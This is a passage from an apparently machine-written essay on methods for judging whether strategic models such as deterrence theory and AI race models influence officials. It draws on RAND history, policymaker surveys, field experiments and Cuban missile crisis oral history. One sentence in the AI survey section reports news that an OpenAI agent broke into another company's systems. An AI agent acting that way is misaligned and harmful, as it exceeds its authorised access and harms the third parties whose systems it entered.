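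These careers are a poor guide to what the officials did. In May 2026, Krishnan helped arrange for the government to examine new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for 30 days before release, which might have surprised someone who knew only that he was an investor serving in an administration hostile to regulation. Clayton's appointment came five days after companies signed the White House accord on AI, so it cannot explain the accord, although he might have advised on it in his intelligence post.

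### Why selection looks like influence

Ministers often appoint people who already agree with them. Suppose 50 of 100 ministers favour a model of deterrence before they choose any staff. Of those 50, 40 hire a strategist who believes in the model, and only 10 of the other 50 do. Suppose also that the strategists have no effect. Ministers who favoured the model follow it 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, regardless of whom they hire.

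| | Offices with a strategist | Offices without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministers who already favoured the model | 40 | 10 |
| Other ministers | 10 | 40 |
| Offices that follow the model | 34 | 16 |

Offices with a strategist follow the model more than twice as often, even though no strategist changed anything. A researcher who compared ministers with the same starting views would find no difference between offices with and without a strategist, but it is hard to know what a minister thought before appointing one.

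Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Banks had long been a hawk on China, so he might have introduced the bill without the fellow, and he might have wanted a fellow because he was already working on the subject.

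### Comparisons that help

Researchers can compare an office before and after a strategist arrives. This works badly when the strategist and a new minister arrive together, as Hitch and McNamara did. Enthoven's case is more useful, because he reached the Pentagon eight months before McNamara. The budget changed only after McNamara put Hitch in charge of it, which suggests that having a RAND analyst in the building was not enough. (Enthoven's first office did not control the budget, so this is a weak test.)

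The evidence is stronger if someone other than the minister decides which departments get strategists. In the mid-1960s President Johnson ordered every executive department to set up an office modelled on Enthoven's, whether or not its head wanted one. If departments whose heads had shown no interest in systems analysis then began to make different decisions, the heads' choice to bring in strategists could not explain the change.

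Another approach is to compare people who got the job with equally qualified people who did not. Fellowships suit this because many more people apply than succeed. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes one such programme, whose fellows develop proposals for AI policy. Researchers could check whether officials adopted the fellows' proposals more often than those of applicants who narrowly missed out. For congressional fellowships, they would also need to compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but did not get one. Otherwise the members' own interest in AI could explain the result.

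When a minister overruled a recruit, inferring a policy's origin from the recruit's career can also credit him with an idea he opposed. In 1961 Enthoven advised McNamara not to ask to see every study done in the department, because he feared that people would press the analysts to distort their findings. McNamara insisted on seeing them all and told his staff to keep the studies honest. Open access to studies became one of the principles of the new system, and Enthoven later praised it.

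### McNamara's change of doctrine with the same staff

McNamara moved from counterforce to assured destruction while his staff hardly changed. In 1961 and 1962 he defended counterforce in speeches that Kaufmann helped write. By November 1963 he was using assured destruction to justify the size of the missile force, and Hitch, Enthoven and Kaufmann all still worked for him. Their RAND background had not changed, so it cannot by itself explain why the doctrine did.

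This counts against the claim that McNamara favoured counterforce simply because he had hired people from RAND, but it doesn't show whether he overruled them or they changed their minds first and persuaded him. His staff's calculations in 1963 gave him a reason to stop promising to limit American deaths. But the official who reviewed that year's plan expected Enthoven to supply a new rationale for the same number of missiles, as an analyst might do for a superior who had already decided. Dated staff papers could help show which explanation is right. If Enthoven's office was arguing for assured destruction before McNamara showed any doubts about counterforce, the recruits probably persuaded him.

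The budgeting system stayed in place when McNamara moved from defending counterforce to defending assured destruction, and his staff calculated the damage that different forces would do in both periods. The careers of the RAND analysts are therefore better evidence about how the Pentagon compared weapons than about why it preferred one nuclear strategy to another.

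## What officials say they use, and what experiments on officials find

A strategist's career can show which models he brought into government but not whether anyone there used them, so researchers have asked officials directly. The largest surveys come from the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, an American university. The political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch ran the first with the project's help.

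### Three surveys of American officials

For *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) listed senior posts in making, analysing or carrying out national security policy at seven departments and agencies, then looked for the people who had held them under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. They found contact details for 915 people, of whom 234 completed the survey. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, signed the invitation. The respondents had spent an average of 24 years in government, and about a quarter had a doctorate.

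The TRIP Project's *2017 TRIP Survey of Policymakers* (2018) reports answers from 625 trade, development and security officials who had served under Clinton, George W. Bush or Barack Obama. The latest survey, reported in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023), went to 3,579 people from the same three fields who had served under George W. Bush, Obama or Donald Trump. Only 291 of them (8 percent) answered any of the questions.

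In 2011 and 2017, officials rated how useful different kinds of social science research are to policymakers. Formal models are mathematical models, such as Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race.

| Kind of research | "Very useful", 2011 | "Very useful", 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area studies | 66% | 48% |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 53% |
| Historical case studies | 54% | 40% |
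| Policy analysis | 53% | 64% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 36% |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 7% |
| Formal models | 4% | 10% |

Officials in both years preferred knowledge of particular places and cases to formal models. The figures for mathematical work may be higher in 2017 only because trade and development officials joined that survey. *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?*, a 2022 article on the results, describes important differences between these officials and national security officials. The 2022 survey dropped the question, but it asked officials to choose up to three main sources of information about international affairs, and 20 percent chose academic books or articles.

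The research officials request provides some check on what they say they value. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* (2015) looked at 75 research projects that the State Department had offered to university students. Descriptive, historical or other qualitative work made up 84 percent of the projects, 12 percent called for quantitative skills, and none called for a formal model. But the department knew that undergraduates would do the work, and only three of the projects were about traditional security questions.

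### Theories that officials recognise

Avey and Desch also asked officials about six theories by name. Those who knew a theory said whether it was useful to policymakers and whether it influenced their own government work.

| Theory | Knew it | Very or somewhat useful | Influenced their work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual assured destruction: conflict is less likely when both sides can retaliate | 99% | 86% | 56% |
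| Clash of civilizations: civilizations will matter more than states | 90% | 69% | 32% |
| Population-centric counterinsurgency: protecting civilians matters more than force | 70% | 90% | 65% |
| Structural realism: the distribution of power drives what states do | 69% | 70% | 54% |
| Democratic peace: democracies are unlikely to fight each other | 56% | 65% | 47% |
| Expected utility: leaders weigh costs and benefits rationally | 21% | 60% | 45% |

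(The last two columns leave out officials who did not know the theory. For expected utility, that leaves about 45 people.)

Mutual assured destruction is the only theory of deterrence in the table, and more than half of the officials who knew it said it influenced their work. That share is high for a group whose posts after 1989 included African affairs and refugee programmes. It also seems odd that 33 percent called this theory very useful when only 4 percent said the same of formal models as a research method.

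This is probably because officials seldom encounter strategic models as mathematics. Of those who knew about mutual assured destruction, 69 percent had read about it in journals such as *Foreign Affairs*, 65 percent in opinion pieces and 59 percent in scholarly works, and 56 percent had heard about it from colleagues. Avey and Desch also asked officials for examples of useful and useless research. Several named Thomas Schelling as useful, and one specifically praised his game theory, while other officials named game theory as useless. A low rating for formal models is therefore weak evidence about how much the same ideas influence officials when expressed in words.

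Most officials described their use of social science in general terms. In 2011, 69 percent said its arguments provided intellectual background, 19 percent said they helped provide a common language, and 13 percent said they applied directly. In 2017, 24 percent said they applied directly. This fits Weiss's belief that conceptual use is much more common than instrumental use. Officials also seem to consider symbolic use respectable, since 80 percent in 2017 thought it at least somewhat important to seek out academic research "to provide external support for policy".

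### What the answers leave out

Most of the officials who were sent these surveys did not answer. In 2011, about 122 of the 915 officials on the list said mutual assured destruction influenced their work. The true share would be 13 percent if everyone who didn't reply would have said no, and 90 percent if they all would have said yes. It is probably far from both extremes, but officials who think academic theories are a waste of time are also more likely to ignore a questionnaire about them. The problem is worse for the 2022 survey, in which more than nine in ten did not reply.

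Officials may also want to seem well informed. In a 2011 survey, 72 percent of officials said they related social science arguments to their work at least a few times a month. But when they rated sources of information for their work, only 18 percent called academic books and articles very important, compared with 64 percent for newspapers and 66 percent for classified reports. Both answers can be honest, because a question about social science reminds people of the times they used it. Researchers could measure exaggeration by adding an invented theory to the list and counting how many officials claim to know it.

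The TRIP Project tried another way around this problem in 2017, when it asked officials what stopped their colleagues from using academic work. People can be franker about others than about themselves. The top obstacle was lack of time, which 56 percent called very significant, followed by work that was too abstract, at 45 percent. Only 11 percent called overly quantitative work a very significant obstacle.

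Other errors make influence look smaller than it is. Weiss found that officials forget where their ideas came from. Someone who has planned around secure retaliation for twenty years may think of it as common sense and say that no theory influenced them.

Even an accurate survey answer would not show that a model had changed a decision. Of the officials who knew the clash of civilizations theory, 69 percent considered it useful, but only 32 percent said it had influenced their work. "Influenced my work" could mean that an official chose a different policy, wrote a better briefing or understood a colleague's argument. None of the survey questions about named theories asked which decision would have been different without the theory.

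### How interviewers get better answers

Interviewers can ask that question and reduce some of the other faults too. They do best to start with a list of everyone who held a relevant post, as Avey and Desch did. Such lists miss junior aides and outside consultants, so interviewers usually ask each person whom else to see. Because people tend to recommend their friends and allies, interviewers should start separate chains of recommendations from rival camps, such as the air force and the budget office. They should also record who refuses, since the refusals may all come from one side.

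The order of the questions also matters. Suppose a government has decided to shorten the safety tests for its military AI. An interviewer does better to start by asking how the department chose the length of the tests, which other options it considered and what would have led it to choose one of them. Starting with "Did the idea of an AI race influence you?" suggests an answer. If the official brings up a race unprompted, that is stronger evidence, although he could be repeating the department's public explanation. The interviewer can then ask when he first heard the argument, from whom and at which meeting, and check those details against documents and other people's accounts.

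Interviewers also compare accounts from people with different interests. If the official who wanted to keep the longer tests also remembers that a briefing on race models changed the minister's mind, her account is stronger evidence than the briefer's. Agreement between witnesses is weaker evidence when they have discussed the decision or read the same book about it, and all of them may misremember events from long ago. Careful interviews can reveal much more about a single decision than a survey can, but they can't show how often models influence decisions.

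### Surveys about AI competition

Researchers have rarely surveyed policymakers about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions about AI. That study surveyed 690 local officials, who do not decide how the US competes with China.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed a more relevant group of 111 national security practitioners and experts, 87 percent of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Fifty-four percent thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. As a group, the respondents leaned towards safety over speed. Among those who estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe and also said what level of risk they considered acceptable, 61 percent put the risk at or above that level.

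These answers show what the respondents feared, but not whether those fears came from a race model or affected what they did in office. As a group, the respondents were also more cautious than official policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Some respondents may have opposed that strategy, and others may have helped carry it out despite their doubts.

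The sample is also unusual. Ninety-three percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the survey closed on July 15, 2026, just before news that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems. Opinions may have changed since then.

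*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes reporters who found senior Biden officials much blunter in private than in public about keeping China from winning in AI. This is some evidence that the race rationale was more than a public justification. But officials who brief reporters anonymously are still trying to persuade someone, and we can't tell which officials the reporters interviewed or how they questioned them.

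### Telling Brazilian mayors about research

Experiments can test whether a finding influences officials without relying on the officials' own explanations. The researcher randomly chooses which officials learn about the finding, then compares what the two groups do. With enough officials, the groups should be alike in everything else, so any difference in their behavior is probably due to the finding.

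*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, where elected mayors have real power over local policy. In one experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve children's test scores. They were then willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn what a real study had found. Those who saw a result moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter of the officials did not change theirs at all.

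The officials were no more open to results that confirmed their opinions than to results that contradicted them. This is weak evidence against Dombrowski's view that decision-makers mainly want confirmation. But the subject was not very divisive, and the experiment measured their beliefs only minutes after they saw the results.

The other experiment measured policy. At a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016, the researchers randomly invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. Another 937 mayors received no invitation. Thirty-eight percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality used such reminders.

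In the uninvited group, 32 percent did. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. The fair comparison is between everyone invited and everyone not invited, rather than between mayors who came and mayors who stayed away, because the keenest mayors were probably the most likely to come. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so a 10-point effect on them corresponds to a gap of about four points between the two groups.

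If the mayors who attended were otherwise like the uninvited ones, about 42 in every 100 used reminders, and 32 of those 42 would have used them anyway. A researcher who counted every mayor who heard the research and then followed it would overstate its influence fourfold.

The session may have worked partly by reminding mayors about unpaid taxes or telling them that tax reminder letters existed. The researchers found no increase in the use of financial incentives for paying, another common tax policy, which makes a general reminder a less likely explanation. They also acknowledge that a plain recommendation, without any evidence, might have worked as well. Reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, so research could influence this decision more easily than one about a costly, complex or disputed policy.

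### When officials already have the evidence

Even cheap and proven policies often go unused. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to letters and emails, for example to get more people to pay their bills on time. The cities had helped design the trials and received the results, but they later adopted the tested changes in 27 percent of cases.

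The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30 percent of the changes that had a clear positive effect and 25 percent of those that seemed to make things worse. The biggest factor was whether the city had already been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities that had been adopted the change in 14 of 21 cases, compared with 6 of 52 for the rest. Academics and specialists in such trials had expected a gap of 11 percentage points between the two groups, but it was 55.

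Whether a city already had a letter was not random, so something else about those letters could explain part of the gap. But the gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. They think the main cause is inertia, since rewording a letter that already goes out every month is much easier than setting up a new one. Forgetting was probably not the problem, because city staff recalled the results correctly in 14 of the 15 cases the researchers could check.

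If the same is true of strategy, a model should have more effect when it is used to change something a government already does regularly. McNamara's advisers from RAND had this advantage in 1961, because the military was going to revise its war plan anyway. If a model implied that two rival countries should merge their AI projects, the merger would require new institutions, so officials could be fully convinced and still not act.

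### An experiment with a race model

No one seems to have randomly assigned a model of deterrence or of an AI race to heads of government, and no one could do it well. There are too few leaders, since reliably detecting a rise from 32 to 42 percent in the share who choose some policy would take about 360 in each group, and the United Nations has only 193 member states. Practically every security official has also heard of mutual assured destruction, so almost no one would be left for a comparison group. Leaders also react to each other, so briefing one would change the situation facing the rest. And few governments would let a researcher experiment with their decisions about nuclear weapons.

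The closest existing experiment on officials was part of the TRIP Project's 2017 survey. Researchers asked officials to imagine a policy that a certain share of international relations experts thought would benefit the United States, and randomly varied that share. When the share was 52 percent, 27 percent of officials said this would make them more likely to support the policy. When it was 74 percent, 56 percent said so, and when it was 93 percent, 77 percent did. Officials seem to care about scholarly consensus, but they were predicting their own reactions to an unnamed, hypothetical policy, and strategic models rarely have such broad support among experts.

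A more useful experiment could recruit officers at military staff colleges and civilian officials on training courses. They would all receive the same facts about competition in AI and be randomly split into three groups. One group would get no model, another would hear a race model presented as a reason to hurry, and the third would hear the same model with Armstrong and colleagues' advice to build trust and merge projects. A week later, in what looked like a separate exercise, each participant would advise a government whose rival had just pulled ahead. They would decide how much safety testing to give up and whether to propose talks. About 90 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points.

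The exercise would still lack the pressure of a real decision, and participants would know that no one would act on their advice. Researchers could get closer to real work by offering the briefings to government offices in a random order until every office had received one. They could then compare memoranda from offices already briefed with those from offices still waiting.

Researchers could also use either version to test how far to trust the surveys, by asking participants afterward what had influenced their advice. If the briefing changed many people's choices but few of them mentioned it, surveys of officials probably understate the influence of models. If many people credited the briefing but the groups had made the same choices, the surveys probably overstate it.

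## Whether participants' later accounts can be trusted

Former officials are sometimes the only people who can explain a decision, because much of what they thought and said was never written down. But they forget things, protect their reputations and repeat what they have since read. Several claims about the RAND strategists rest on memories like these, such as Kaufmann's recollection, 35 years later, of how generals received his briefing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a good test of how far to trust participants' memories, because historians can now compare them with secret White House recordings and cables from the time.

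The crisis began when American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22. In a private letter on October 26, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hinted that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. On October 28 he agreed to withdraw the missiles, apparently in return only for the promise not to invade.

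### The missile crisis conferences

James Blight, Janet Lang and David Welch developed critical oral history in a series of conferences on the Cuban missile crisis. According to UNH Magazine's *Wage Peace, Not War*, Blight took up security studies at Harvard in the early 1980s because he feared that President Reagan might start a nuclear war. The first conference, in 1987, brought together members of Kennedy's inner circle, including McNamara. Soviet participants joined later, followed by Cubans, among them Fidel Castro.

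The participants talked for several days without scripts or prepared papers. Scholars of the crisis joined them and used documents, many of them newly declassified, to jog and challenge their memories. Unlike in an ordinary interview, other people who had been at the meetings being described were also in the room, so a Soviet ambassador could tell an American speechwriter that the American version of a conversation was wrong.

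The drawback is that participants hear each other and see the documents before they have finished telling their own stories, so a researcher can't tell what they would have remembered unaided. *What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?* (2024) describes interviews that avoided part of this problem. The interviewer asked six former Finnish decision-makers and an American diplomat about Finland's diplomacy in the 1990s, and let them give their own accounts before showing them documents they had written at the time. But some had prepared by going through their private papers, and they evidently talked to each other, since a former Finnish president began her interview by passing on a colleague's compliment about the interviewer's Finnish.

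### Nuclear warheads that Washington had missed

At the Havana conference in January 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, mentioned that it had included tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against troops and nearby bases. McNamara shouted that something was wrong with the translation. American intelligence had not detected any nuclear warheads in Cuba during the crisis. Soviet military documents later confirmed Gribkov's claim. The National Security Archive counts 98 tactical warheads that left Cuba by ship on December 1, 1962: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and six bombs for aircraft.

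Gribkov also said that Moscow had authorised commanders in Cuba to use these weapons if American forces landed. He produced a draft order that the defence minister had never signed, but he and other veterans said the minister had given the authority orally. On October 27 Moscow sent a cable forbidding any use without its orders. The archive treats this as indirect support for the veterans, since it suggests the leadership feared someone might act alone. But a government that had never given the authority might have sent the same cable as a precaution. Historians could confirm that the warheads existed because warheads have to be shipped and stored, while a spoken instruction may leave no record.

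### The secret deal on Turkey

On the evening of October 27, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In his memoir *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his assassination, Kennedy tells Dobrynin that there can be no "quid pro quo" over the missiles in Turkey, but that the president has long wanted to remove them and they will soon be gone. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, notes that Kennedy had drafted the memoir to help his presidential campaign.

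At the Moscow conference in January 1989, Dobrynin objected to this version. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, then confessed that he had edited the book. He said Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit that this was part of the deal", and that he had cut the passage because the arrangement was still secret. He counted six people who had known about it. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, had put the number at nine in his memoir a year earlier, and had still described the offer as an assurance rather than a bargain.

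Before the conference, Bernstein's 1980 article *Cuban Missile Crisis* had used declassified papers to show that Kennedy privately made a hedged promise to remove the missiles. The remaining dispute was whether the promise was part of the settlement. Dobrynin's cable from the night of the meeting, which the National Security Archive reprints alongside the memoirs, largely answered that. In it, Robert Kennedy says that the president is ready to come to an agreement on Turkey, that removal will take four or five months, and that the president can say nothing about it in public. In a second cable, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding" on the bases.

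Dobrynin had reason to report the conversation accurately because his superiors were about to act on what he wrote, though he could still have misreported it. Sorensen's admission supports Dobrynin's account from the American side, and it is more credible because it was embarrassing to make.

The deal matters for claims about strategic models because the public version made the crisis look like a victory for carefully measured threats. Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, suggests that this version gave the officials who planned the Vietnam War too much faith in such threats. That may be true of President Johnson, who did not know about the deal, according to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. It is a poor explanation for McNamara, Bundy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk, because all three were in the room when Kennedy approved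 the offer.

### A KGB officer's memory and his own cable

Documents have also contradicted participants. On October 26 John Scali, an ABC News correspondent, had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's Washington station chief. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had proposed that the Soviet Union dismantle its missile bases under United Nations supervision, that Castro promise never to accept offensive weapons, and that the United States promise not to invade Cuba. Rusk took this as the first concrete Soviet offer. At the 1989 Moscow conference, Feklisov said the idea had come from Scali, who angrily disagreed.

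In his memoirs, Feklisov denied that he and Scali had discussed any way out of the crisis at that lunch. But Fursenko and Naftali (*Using KGB Documents*) found the cable he sent to Moscow that night, which describes Scali wondering aloud whether Castro could offer to remove the missiles in return for an American guarantee. The memoir is therefore wrong about what they discussed. The cable can't settle who raised the idea first, because each man, in his report at the time, credited the other with it.

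The KGB's delivery records were more useful than either man's memory. Feklisov's cable reached Moscow at 2:20 p.m. on October 27, almost a day after Khrushchev had sent his first letter. It then sat in the KGB chairman's office for four hours, and by the time the foreign ministry received it, Khrushchev had sent his second letter too. The lunch could not have influenced either letter, even though both men were proud of their part in ending the crisis. It did affect Washington, where officials read Khrushchev's first letter in the light of Scali's report. (Few other scholars have had access to these KGB files, so Fursenko and Naftali's findings are hard to check.)

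### Kramer's objection to Soviet witnesses

In 1990 the Cold War scholar Mark Kramer criticised the reliance on Soviet participants. *What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?* summarises his critique: he praised the method as innovative but warned that witnesses misremember and try to shape how others interpret the past. Both problems were worse on the Soviet side, where historians had few documents to check accounts against. Blanton writes that the conferences had to depend on the largely uncorroborated memories of ageing veterans and their children. One of those children was Sergo Mikoyan, whose father was Khrushchev's deputy. Khrushchev's memoirs were little help as a check because, as Garthoff observes in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, they tell parts of the story as he wanted people to remember it. The same difficulty affects the interviews about deterrence that BDM, an American contractor,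 conducted with former Soviet officials.

Blight, Welch and their co-author Bruce Allyn defended their approach in a reply. One argument for it is that officials seldom write down what they felt and feared, which Blight and Lang wanted to reconstruct. The founders also used scholars and documents to catch mistakes in testimony rather than taking it on trust. Waiting for the archives would have risked losing the witnesses, who were getting old. As late as September 1994, the Russian archives had released only about 700 pages on the crisis.

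Later evidence partly supports each side. Documents confirmed what Gribkov told historians about weapons they had not known to look for, but Feklisov's account of the lunch was wrong. Kramer's warning applies most strongly when a Soviet witness describes a leader's private motives, especially at second hand, because historians may never find a document that confirms or refutes the account.

### What the White House tapes showed

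President Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings with the ExComm, the group of advisers he assembled for the Cuban missile crisis. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, published by History News Network, Sheldon Stern, a historian who has written three books about the recordings, uses them to test the memoirs. According to the usual story, Robert Kennedy cleverly proposed accepting Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second. People called this the "Trollope Ploy", after a plot device in Anthony Trollope's novels in which a woman treats a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal.

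On the tape of October 27, the president repeatedly refuses to ignore the second letter. He says that to any rational person "it will look like a very fair trade", and predicts that Khrushchev will raise Turkey again whatever the Americans write. He eventually agrees to try answering the first letter, mostly to satisfy his advisers, and that evening sends his brother to make the secret offer.

Robert Kennedy, Bundy and Sorensen can all be heard arguing for something like the ploy, so Stern slightly overstates the case when he calls it a myth. But the memoirs were wrong about how much the president relied on it and about what ended the crisis. Stern concludes more broadly, in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*, that *Thirteen Days* can no longer be considered a reliable account of the meetings.

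Recordings have limits too. Stern points out that transcribing a poor recording requires judgments about what people said. People also lie at the time as well as afterwards. On October 28 Kennedy telephoned former President Eisenhower, who asked whether the Soviets had attached any other conditions. Kennedy said no, apart from the promise not to invade. That was untrue, but a historian who had only that call would have strong evidence for it.

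### Remembering a theory learned later

The story of the ploy also shows how an explanation can enter people's memories after the event. Two journalists published it less than two weeks after the crisis, using leaks from the Kennedy brothers. Participants and scholars later argued over whether Robert Kennedy, Bundy or someone else had thought of the ploy, but hardly anyone asked whether it had really been the plan. Some participants were protecting the secret deal, so the error was not entirely honest. But people who knew nothing of the deal had no obvious reason to doubt the story.

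Strategic theory can enter memory in the same way. Suppose an official opposed an air strike in 1962 because she feared the fighting would spread. Some years later she reads Thomas Schelling, who argued that a state can put pressure on a rival by creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls. In 1987 she tells a conference that the administration was deliberately manipulating risk. She may believe this, but in 1962 she was only frightened. A historian who accepted her account would credit Schelling with influencing a decision she made before she had read him.

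Records from the time are not always enough to show that a later account is mistaken. According to Dobrynin's cable, Robert Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union would "undoubtedly" retaliate in Europe if the United States bombed the missile sites, and that events might get out of control. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein think the first warning weakened the American threat, because Kennedy was admitting how dangerous an attack would be. By Schelling's reasoning, the second warning could have strengthened the threat. Kennedy may have been applying a theory, or he may just have been exhausted and worried. If an aide remembered decades later that Kennedy had been using Schelling's ideas, we would still need evidence that Kennedy knew them before October 1962.

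Participants' accounts can also shape scholarship, which can then shape what participants remember. In their first public accounts, Scali and Roger Hilsman, a State Department official, misremembered the proposal from the lunch, saying that Khrushchev, rather than Castro, would promise to keep offensive weapons out of Cuba. Graham Allison repeated their version in *Essence of Decision* (1971), one of the best-known studies of how governments make choices. A participant who read Allison's book and then confirmed that version would have added no new evidence.

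Critical oral history may increase this danger, because its conferences bring former officials and political scientists together for days. McNamara left them convinced that empathy with an enemy was the most important protection against nuclear war. He offered this as a lesson, and it shouldn't be read as a description of how he made decisions in 1962, since Bernstein finds that the ExComm hardly tried to see the crisis from the Soviet side.

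### Questioning a witness

Interviewers should first ask witnesses what they did, then what they thought, especially decades later, when witnesses have had time to learn the theory. If someone remembers being briefed on a model in March 1961, a historian can look for the briefing in an appointment diary. Historians should also check delivery times, as the KGB's records show.

Statements against interest, such as a minister's admission that a junior adviser changed her mind, deserve extra weight, but people's interests change. Blanton writes that McNamara and Bundy began to correct the public story in the early 1980s because Reagan's brinkmanship alarmed them. By then, former officials who wanted to discourage brinkmanship had a reason to stress Kennedy's willingness to compromise. Historians therefore have to consider what a witness wanted when speaking as well as at the time of the decision.

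Documents are most useful after the witness has given a first account. American Diplomacy (1999) suggests building interviews with retired diplomats around newly declassified papers from their time in office, which can bring back details that general questions miss. The historian can then compare the account with those papers, and should check the reasoning as well as the terms used. If a former official said that assured destruction had determined the size of the missile force in 1961, McNamara's memorandum of that September would be evidence against the claim, because in it he justified the force mainly by counterforce.

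Kaufmann's memories of his briefing can be treated the same way. Strategic Air Command's historians support his account of General Power's resistance, but not his explanation for it. His recollection that General LeMay was sympathetic needs to be checked against LeMay's papers from 1960 and 1961.

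## Whether Moscow accepted Western deterrence theory

In the 1970s American specialists disagreed about whether Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Western strategists did. The question mattered in Washington because a threat of retaliation might not deter leaders who expected to survive a nuclear war and win it. According to Ermarth's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* (1978), only a few specialists appreciated the differences between American and Soviet thinking before 1972.

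### Pipes and Garthoff

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, argued that Soviet leaders did not see nuclear war as mutual suicide and thought that the better prepared country, with the better strategy, could win and remain a viable society (Burr and Savranskaya, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, 2009). In 1976 Pipes led Team B, a group of outside experts who wrote a rival to the official American intelligence estimate. The organisers chose people known for their gloomier view of the Soviet threat. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks as you do.

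Soviet civilians often said publicly that nuclear war would be suicide. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* dismissed such remarks as camouflage for real Soviet intentions, which it found in military doctrine. If public statements are interpreted that way, almost nothing a Soviet politician said could be evidence against Pipes's view.

Raymond Garthoff, who had taken part in the talks that led to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, disagreed. He read Soviet military writing, including a restricted General Staff journal, and concluded that Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence and considered it basically stable. But according to *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), he relied mainly on open sources and conversations with Soviet diplomats to judge whether Soviet leaders accepted their own vulnerability. Soviet diplomats called their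 country's policy "deterrence", while military experts generally kept that word for American policy. An American who talked mostly to diplomats could easily have misunderstood what the officers thought.

Participants in the dispute mixed up three claims: that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war, that they reasoned like Western theorists and so accepted that both sides should be able to retaliate, and that they learned this reasoning from the West. Either of the first two could be true without the one after it.

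### The BDM interviews

The best-known evidence comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study by the contractor BDM for Andrew Marshall's office at the Pentagon. John Hines, a former US Army officer who had trained as a Soviet specialist, interviewed former Soviet officials for the study between about 1990 and 1994. Its second volume contains 40 records of interviews with 22 Soviet officials and analysts, as well as interviews with seven Americans. The Soviet group included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff (which planned Soviet military operations), rocket force generals, missile designers and Communist Party staff. None of them had belonged to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, so their accounts of its members' beliefs were second-hand.

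Hines worked from a standard list of questions, though in later interviews he used it only as a guide. He tried to interview people separately, so that they would not intimidate each other or agree on a story, and he interviewed the best informed more than once. A third of the records come from two men. Seven are from General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the writing of the General Staff's main work on strategy, and six are from Vitalii Tsygichko, who built mathematical models of war in Europe.

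Hines could not always interview witnesses separately. He interviewed General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, in the office of the party official Vitalii Kataev, who joined in. Many witnesses also disliked tape recorders. Of the records of Danilevich's last six interviews, three are based on tapes, one is based on notes, and two are paraphrased summaries. The records for Korobushin and for General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, are based on notes. For some other interviews, the interviewer wrote a summary from memory soon afterwards.

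Some questions were leading. In December 1992 Hines explained to Danilevich what he took to be the essence of deterrence, then asked how far Soviet leaders had understood it. Danilevich told him he was right. But when Hines asked how the Politburo and the General Staff had come to realise that nuclear weapons had no military use, Danilevich replied that neither had.

### Fear of nuclear war

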